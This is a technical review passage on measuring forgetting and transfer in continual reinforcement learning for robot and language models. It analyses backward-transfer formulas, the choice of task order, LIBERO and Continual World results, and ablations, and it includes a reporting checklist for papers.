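Li and colleagues' backward transfer formula magnifies the effect of a bad start, because the score just after training on the first task is a reference at every later stage. In a sequence of T tasks, the weight of that score is

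w_1 = (1/(T − 1)) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(T − 1)).

This is 11/18, or 0.61, with four tasks, 0.52 with five, and 0.31 with ten. NBT gives every task except the last an equal weight of 1/(T − 1), which is 0.33 with four tasks, 0.25 with five, and 0.11 with ten.

In the worked matrix, if task A's score just after training were 9 points higher by luck, measured forgetting would be 5.5 points higher with this formula and 3 points higher with NBT.

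In Li and colleagues' data, backward transfer is the average later error minus the weighted average of the errors just after training, so a negative value means improvement. For sequences that began with urban merging, it was 1.46 − 13.69 = −12.23 metres. The first task contributed 11/18 × 21.52 = 13.15 metres of the 13.69. The average final error was 1.28 metres, only slightly better than the roughly 1.5 metres for sequences that began with other tasks.

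Final error was much better for comparing methods than current-task error or backward transfer. The replay method SyReM had the lowest average final error, and its lead over the next method was larger than the typical variation between seeds in 16 or 17 of the 24 orders, depending on the error measure. For the other two metrics, the best method had such a lead in only 2 to 11 orders. In *Continual World*, too, the top two methods by final success stayed the same across orders, while forward transfer gave conflicting rankings. With only a few orders, comparisons of average final performance are likely to be the most dependable.

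#### Choosing a favourable order

A benchmark's designer can also affect the scores by choosing the task order. In five image-classification experiments, Bell and Lawrence compared orders that put dissimilar tasks next to each other with orders that put similar ones together. Average forgetting, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.035 to 0.105 lower when neighbouring tasks were dissimilar. This supports Li and Hiratani's advice to make neighbouring tasks dissimilar, although such orders were significantly better than random ones in only one experiment. Differences of this size can be larger than those between competing methods, so a paper should explain how its task order was chosen.

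### A reporting checklist

- Name the base policy, describe how it was prepared, and state whether its training data included any of the training or held-out tasks.
- List all training and held-out tasks, with the rule for choosing them. Separate held-out tasks that resemble the training tasks from those that need different skills.
- State the number of test episodes, the starting positions, the time limit and how the policy picks actions. Keep these the same in every row of the matrix.
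- Give the training budget for each task and the rule for choosing a checkpoint.
- List every task order, explain how it was chosen, and say which orders were used for tuning.
- Give the number of seeds in each order. Run every method in the same orders.
- Report each metric separately for each order, with its standard error, and group the orders by starting task if there are enough of them.
- Report the standard deviation between seeds and the standard deviation between orders, after correcting the latter for chance.
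- Print the formula for every metric, including its sign, its baseline and the tasks it leaves out.
- Report AVG and ZS with their changes from row 0, and NBT with learned success.
- For learning-speed forward transfer, describe the single-task reference runs and anything that restarts when the task changes.
- Publish the full success matrix for every run, including row 0, and the result of every test episode.

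## Reading the metrics together to find what went wrong

A low AVG can have several causes, and a low NBT is not always good news. To find the cause, it helps to divide each task's history into three periods: before its own training, during it and afterwards. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forgetting*, a study of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, give an exact formula for this. With NBT in place of backward transfer, it is

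AVG = base average + ((T − 1)/T) × FWT + own-training gain − ((T − 1)/T) × NBT.

The own-training gain is the mean of S_{j,j} − S_{j−1,j} over all T tasks. The first three terms add up to learned success, so this equation is the earlier identity with those terms in place of learned success. For the worked matrix, it gives 45 + 6 + 32 − 5.5 = 77.5.

| Pattern | Likely problem | What to check next |
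|---|---|---|
| High learned success, high NBT | Later training overwrote earlier skills | Which later task did it, and how fast the skill returns with retraining |
| Low learned success, low NBT, FWT near zero | The policy learned little | Longer training, or a weaker penalty on changing weights |
| Low learned success, low NBT, very negative FWT | Earlier tasks damaged later ones before their turn | The entries above the diagonal |
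| NBT and FWT of exactly zero | Possibly none: the method may fix both values | AVG, storage, and whether the robot must be told which task it is doing |
| AVG close to 1/T | Only the last task still works | The whole last row |
| Failure on old and new tasks alike | Unsuitable training data, or a change in how the robot scales its actions | An old checkpoint, tested again with its original settings |

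### Six runs split into three periods

The table applies the formula to Hu and colleagues' runs on the five LIBERO-Spatial tasks. The base average and AVG are their figures, and the other columns are calculated from their FWT and NBT. All values are percentages or percentage points.

| Run | Base average | Before own training | During own training | Afterwards | AVG | Learned success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
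| Sequential fine-tuning | 56.9 | +3.1 | +21.4 | −0.2 | 81.2 | 81.4 |
| EWC | 56.9 | +1.2 | +8.6 | −0.6 | 66.1 | 66.7 |
| Separate adapter per task | 56.9 | 0.0 | +22.7 | 0.0 | 79.6 | 79.6 |
| Supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning | 56.9 | −43.0 | +79.0 | −63.0 | 29.9 | 92.9 |
| Small network | 66.8 | −50.7 | +6.1 | −9.1 | 13.1 | 22.2 |
| All weights trained, no LoRA | 56.9 | −40.3 | +23.4 | −32.7 | 7.3 | 40.0 |

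Hu and colleagues report an FWT of 3.9 ± 1.5 for sequential fine-tuning in their main results but 0.3 ± 0.5 in the table of ablations (experiments that change one component at a time). The run's NBT is also 0.3 ± 0.5, and every other figure for it matches, so someone probably copied the NBT entry into the wrong column. The calculation above uses 3.9. Using 0.3 would move 2.9 points from the first period to the second, without changing AVG or learned success.

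### Overwriting

The supervised run, with an NBT of 78.7 points, is the clearest case of overwriting. Its success rate just after learning each task averaged 93%. If it reached about that rate on the last task, its final success rate on the other four averaged about 14%.

NBT measures only part of the damage. FWT was −53.8, with a standard error of 0.0 over three seeds. The seeds probably agree so closely because, in every seed, success on each task had fallen to zero before training on that task began. Training on one task therefore erased the base policy's ability on tasks still to come, as well as on those already trained.

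Overwriting can also be gradual. Zhu and colleagues trained their physical robot on five two-armed tasks without replay, and the final scores, in training order, were 0, 5, 43, 50 and 93. The average of 38.3 describes none of these tasks well. The robot had lost more on older tasks, so in this case the length of the sequence matters as much as the average loss.

### Damage before a task's turn

The small network's NBT of 11.4 points leaves out most of its decline, because a calculated 50.7 points of the loss came before the network trained on each task.

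The learning algorithm probably made this worse. If the later tasks had base success rates near the 66.8% average, an FWT of −63.4 means their success rates had fallen to about 3% by the time training on them began. At that rate, about 78% of GRPO's groups of eight attempts contain no success and provide no learning signal. The policy then learns the later tasks poorly, so it has little performance to lose on them and NBT records little forgetting.

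An evaluator can catch this by also measuring loss against row 0:

loss from base = (1/T) Σ max(0, S_{0,j} − S_{T,j}), summed over j = 1 to T.

Counting only the falls keeps gains from hiding losses, but it also counts noise as forgetting. With 50 episodes per test and success rates near 50%, an unchanged policy would show about 4 points of forgetting on average. The plain change in AVG from row 0 does not have this bias, so it is best to report both.

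The two kinds of loss can be very different. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained models that handle images and text on five reasoning tasks. One four-billion-parameter model had an NBT of 17.7 points, calculated from its published averages, yet finished above its starting accuracy on all five tasks, so it had lost only part of what it learned. Hu and colleagues' small network had a lower NBT but had lost most of what it started with.

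### Poor learning

On the main LIBERO suites, forgetting explains very little of the difference between methods. NBT was between −2.4 and 4.7 points for every method Hu and colleagues tested, so it lowered AVG by at most 3.8 points. The table gives their AVG and the calculated learned success.

| Method | Spatial: AVG | Spatial: learned | Object: AVG | Object: learned | Long: AVG | Long: learned |
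|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 81.2 | 81.4 | 93.2 | 94.0 | 89.8 | 87.9 |
| EWC | 66.1 | 66.7 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 |
| Expert replay | 80.2 | 80.7 | 88.8 | 92.4 | 88.8 | 88.6 |
| Dark experience replay | 73.4 | 77.2 | 89.1 | 89.7 | 87.6 | 88.2 |
| Separate adapter per task | 79.6 | 79.6 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| SLCA | 69.9 | 69.4 | 84.1 | 82.8 | 86.9 | 85.9 |
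| RETAIN | 66.0 | 68.3 | 76.6 | 77.2 | 86.2 | 87.5 |
| Multi-task reference | 85.8 | – | 95.7 | – | 90.5 | – |

Dark experience replay trains the policy to reproduce its own earlier outputs. SLCA uses a lower learning rate for the pretrained backbone than for the part that produces actions.

EWC finished 15.1 points below sequential fine-tuning on LIBERO-Spatial. Forgetting accounts for only 0.3 points of that gap, and the rest comes from EWC learning less. Someone who saw only EWC's NBT of 0.7 would think it had worked. On LIBERO-Long, its learned success was almost as high as sequential fine-tuning's, but the base policy already succeeded 83% of the time there, so learning slowly could make little difference to the score.

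RETAIN shows that restricting weight changes can directly limit learning. It keeps only half of the change to the weights after each task. Its calculated gain in learned success over the base average was 47% of sequential fine-tuning's gain on LIBERO-Spatial and 56% on LIBERO-Object.

The same trade-off appears in language models. In *Beyond Forgetting*, penalising divergence from the policy saved before the current task improved the backward-transfer term by 5.4 points but cut the own-training gain by 5.0. Including a small improvement in forward transfer, the final average rose by only 1.1 points.

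If poor learning is the problem, more training should help. Hu and colleagues tested this in the three settings where sequential fine-tuning trailed the multi-task reference most, by about 5 points. They doubled the training episodes on the task with the lowest success, and the gap closed. In a five-task sequence, this adds 20% to the training. The result supports the diagnosis, though sequential fine-tuning received extra training that the reference did not get.

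### Zeros that follow from the design

When each task has its own adapter, training on one task can't affect any other, so NBT, FWT and the change in held-out success are 0.0 on all three suites.

The standard errors are also 0.0. If Hu and colleagues had tested each task again at the end with fresh, random episodes, sampling error would have produced small differences, so they must have reused the earlier scores or repeated identical tests. In *Continual World*, by contrast, PackNet's forgetting is 0.00 with a 90% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.01. PackNet can't forget, because it freezes the weights that a task uses, so the width of that interval is an estimate of how much noise the tests add.

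For methods like these, AVG is the informative metric. Separate adapters came within 1.6 points of sequential fine-tuning on every suite, but their storage grows with each task and the system must know which adapter to load.

### A policy that can do only its last task

Wołczyk and colleagues report that sequential fine-tuning finishes *Continual World* with an average success of 0.10 after ten tasks and 0.05 after twenty. Multiplying each average by the number of tasks gives 1.0, the total for a policy that does the last task perfectly and fails all the others. The average therefore seems to have halved because there are twice as many tasks, not because the policy got worse.

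The agent gets a new output layer on the second pass through the ten tasks, so the last task has two columns in the matrix. The agent can do the task with the newer output layer but apparently not with the older one, so the average includes both a success and a failure for a task the agent can do.

The full results for the 20-stage sequence contain several other patterns. Learned success is again the sum of final success and forgetting.

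| Method | Final success | Forgetting | Learned success (calculated) | Learning-speed forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| A-GEM | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| L2 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.45 | −0.71 |
| VCL | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.49 | −0.49 |
| MAS | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.51 | −0.52 |
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.62 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
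| Perfect Memory | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.19 | −1.34 |
| Multi-task reference | 0.51 | – | – | – |
| Multi-task reference, rewards rescaled | 0.65 | – | – | – |

A-GEM uses stored experience to adjust each update to avoid harming old tasks. Its metrics are nearly the same as those of sequential fine-tuning, so this protection had almost no effect.

L2 penalises all weight changes equally, while EWC, MAS and VCL are designed to protect the weights that matter most. Forgetting was 0.02 for both L2 and EWC, but learned success was 0.17 lower for L2. L2's forward transfer of −0.71 is consistent with this, since it means the agent learned the tasks much more slowly than it would have learned each one alone. L2's main problem is that the agent learns poorly, and a stronger penalty would make it learn even less well.

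PackNet learned about as well as sequential fine-tuning and retained what it learned. But its forward transfer fell from 0.21 on the first ten stages to 0.17 on the second ten, which repeated the same tasks. Sequential fine-tuning's forward transfer fell further, from 0.32 to 0.08. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest lost plasticity or poor exploration as possible reasons.

Perfect Memory kept all past experience but reached a learned success of only 0.19, so its low forgetting score of 0.07 means little. The researchers suspect the old data restricted the critic.

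#### Why the multi-task reference is not a ceiling

PackNet's 0.80 is well above both multi-task scores. The tasks in *Continual World* have rewards of different sizes, so tasks with large rewards can dominate the updates when an agent trains on all of them together. This would explain why rescaling the rewards helped. Sequential training mostly avoids the problem because it deals with one reward scale at a time. The tasks also compete for one network in multi-task training, whereas PackNet reserves part of the network for each task.

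Hu and colleagues' tasks all have a reward of 0 or 1. On these tasks, the multi-task reference ended with a higher score than sequential fine-tuning in seven of eight settings, not counting the reordered sequences. The exception was the experiment with different camera positions, where the multi-task reference scored 75.2% and sequential fine-tuning scored 75.5%.

This matters for papers that report results as a share of multi-task performance. PackNet's share would be 157% against the plain reference and 123% against the one with rescaled rewards. A poorly trained reference makes the ratio less meaningful, so a paper should report both success rates.

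### Why some VLA models forget heavily and others barely forget

Two studies from March 2026 seem to disagree. Hu and colleagues found almost no forgetting with plain sequential fine-tuning, while Liu and colleagues found that VLA models needed replay. The table gives Liu and colleagues' results, with their average success rate used as the measure of learned success. Their NBT averages losses over all later stages.

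| Model and suite | Sequential: learned | Sequential: NBT | EWC: learned | EWC: NBT | Replay: learned | Replay: NBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0, LIBERO-Object | 91.0 | 69.6 | 91.0 | 60.8 | 89.8 | −0.7 |
| Pi0, LIBERO-Long | 64.4 | 56.2 | 62.2 | 54.3 | 58.6 | −7.0 |
| GR00T N1.5, LIBERO-Object | 96.4 | 75.2 | 82.6 | 76.6 | 96.2 | 0.4 |
| GR00T N1.5, LIBERO-Long | 85.2 | 75.8 | 81.6 | 72.8 | 83.6 | 8.2 |

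Without replay, this is plain overwriting. EWC hardly reduced it, and for GR00T on LIBERO-Object it lowered learned success by 13.8 points as well.

Liu and colleagues' models learned from demonstrations, though, and Hu and colleagues' supervised run forgot about as much. Where the experiments overlap, they agree.

Hu and colleagues attribute the low forgetting to a combination of reinforcement learning, a large pretrained model and LoRA. Liu and colleagues' results confirm that the last two are not enough. Pi0 used LoRA for its language model and action head. GR00T lost about 75 points even though its vision and language parts were frozen, so all its forgetting must have come from changes to the action head.

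#### How strong the ablations are

The evidence that reinforcement learning matters is strong, because several studies of language models found the same. The evidence on model size is weaker, because Hu and colleagues' small network differed from the VLA model in architecture and pretraining as well as size. They argue that in a very large network, an update for a new task is likely to be almost unrelated to the weights that old skills depend on. To test this, they estimated how sharply the loss on the pretraining tasks rises in the direction of a new task's update. On a scale from 0 to 1, they got 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one. But they scaled each network's values by its own largest entry, which makes the two numbers hard to compare.

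Liu and colleagues separated the effect of model size from that of pretraining by training Pi0 models of different sizes from random weights, with replay. NBT fell from 11.0 points for the smallest model to −5.2 for the largest. They don't report learned success for these models, so poor learning could explain part of the pattern.

The LoRA ablation has a plausible alternative explanation. Hu and colleagues measured how much training changed the weights:

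| Training | Mean effective rank of the change | Spread between layers | Total size of the change (nuclear norm) | NBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32 | 27.5 | 5.7 | 0.48 | 0.3 |
| LoRA, rank 512 | 303.4 | 89.3 | 0.42 | 0.6 |
| All weights | 324.7 | 465.0 | 4.31 | 40.9 |

Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's weights changed. It was similar for rank-512 LoRA and full training, so LoRA's rank limit can't be what prevented forgetting. Hu and colleagues point to the uneven changes between layers under full training. However, full training also changed the weights about ten times as much, and they used the same learning rate and other settings for both methods. Steps that were too big would explain both the forgetting and the low learned success of 40.0%. Repeating full training with a lower learning rate would help settle this.

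### Later tests of the claim

*Beyond Forgetting* (August 2026) suggests that LoRA isn't always necessary. It used reinforcement learning to train all the weights of two models, with four and seven billion parameters, on five sequences of reasoning tasks. Average forgetting was 2.47 points, but the models reached only 88% of multi-task performance, mostly because they learned less.

They closed the gap, on average, by replaying old questions and having the current model generate new answers. The final average rose by 6.4 points: 2.4 from forward transfer, 4.9 from the own-training gain and −0.9 from backward transfer. Anyone looking only at NBT would have concluded that replay did slight harm. The new answers were essential, since on one sequence of ten tasks the final average was 49.9% without replay, 63.3% with new answers and 47.5% with answers saved from an earlier policy. The method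 would not qualify as continual reinforcement learning in the strict sense, because it keeps training on old tasks.

*RL Forgets!*, from July 2026, challenges the claim more directly. It reports average accuracy just after training on each task and at the end of the sequence. The table gives NBT in percentage points, calculated as the difference between these averages multiplied by T/(T − 1), which is 1.25 for five tasks. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) is related to GRPO.

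| Model size | Supervised learning | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 27.8 | 14.5 | 18.5 |
| 4 billion | 28.1 | 13.6 | 17.7 |
| 8 billion | 25.0 | 11.9 | 17.3 |

Reinforcement learning forgot much less than supervised learning, but its loss of 12 to 18 points was still substantial. Abilities outside the sequence also declined. Over 11 other benchmarks, the four-billion-parameter model's average fell from 59.5% to 53.1% with GRPO, 50.9% with GSPO, and 44.9% with supervised learning.

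GRPO's usual penalty, which limits KL divergence on the current task, appears to reduce forgetting in the paper's own results, although the paper also concludes that it doesn't. With the penalty, calculated NBT was 8.1 points for both the two- and four-billion-parameter models, down from 14.5 and 13.6. The smaller model also learned 7.1 points less, which outweighed the reduction in forgetting and lowered its final accuracy by 2.0 points. The larger model's final accuracy rose by 3.7 points. Hu and colleagues set this penalty to zero, so it can't explain their low forgetting.

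The results most likely differ because the studies used different kinds of tasks. *RL Forgets!* combines medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts, chosen partly because they were unfamiliar to the base model. The tasks within a LIBERO suite are closely related. *Beyond Forgetting* also groups related tasks, and on its ten-task sequence, 82% of task pairs pushed the weights in broadly compatible directions. None of these studies varied task similarity while keeping everything else fixed, so this explanation has not been properly tested. Hu and colleagues' result is good evidence about sequences of related tasks on which the policy already has some success, but it may not hold for more varied sequences.

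### Failures that resemble forgetting

*RECALL* (2026) fine-tunes VLA models on newly collected recovery data and describes the result as catastrophic forgetting. In one run on new data alone, the best checkpoint succeeded on 56.4% of the tasks the robot was meant to retain and 0.4% of the tasks the new data was for. With old data mixed in, the rates were 95.6% and 49.2%. A policy that had only overwritten old skills would do well on the new tasks, but this one did poorly on both, perhaps because recovery data shows how to get out of trouble and not how to do a whole task. Collecting more demonstrations of whole tasks might help as much as protecting old skills.

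Action scaling can also cause an apparent loss. Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAN* that changing the range used to rescale a policy's outputs changes what the robot does, even if the weights stay the same. Suppose an output of 0.5 means a joint movement of 0.05 radians under the first task's range. If a later task doubles the range, the same output means 0.10 radians, and the robot may overshoot an object it used to grasp.

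Hong and colleagues fix the range before the first task, using eight short recordings of general movements that include none of the tasks. An evaluator who suspects a scaling problem can load the checkpoint saved just after an old task and test it with the current range. If it now fails, the scaling is at least part of the cause, because that checkpoint's weights have not changed.
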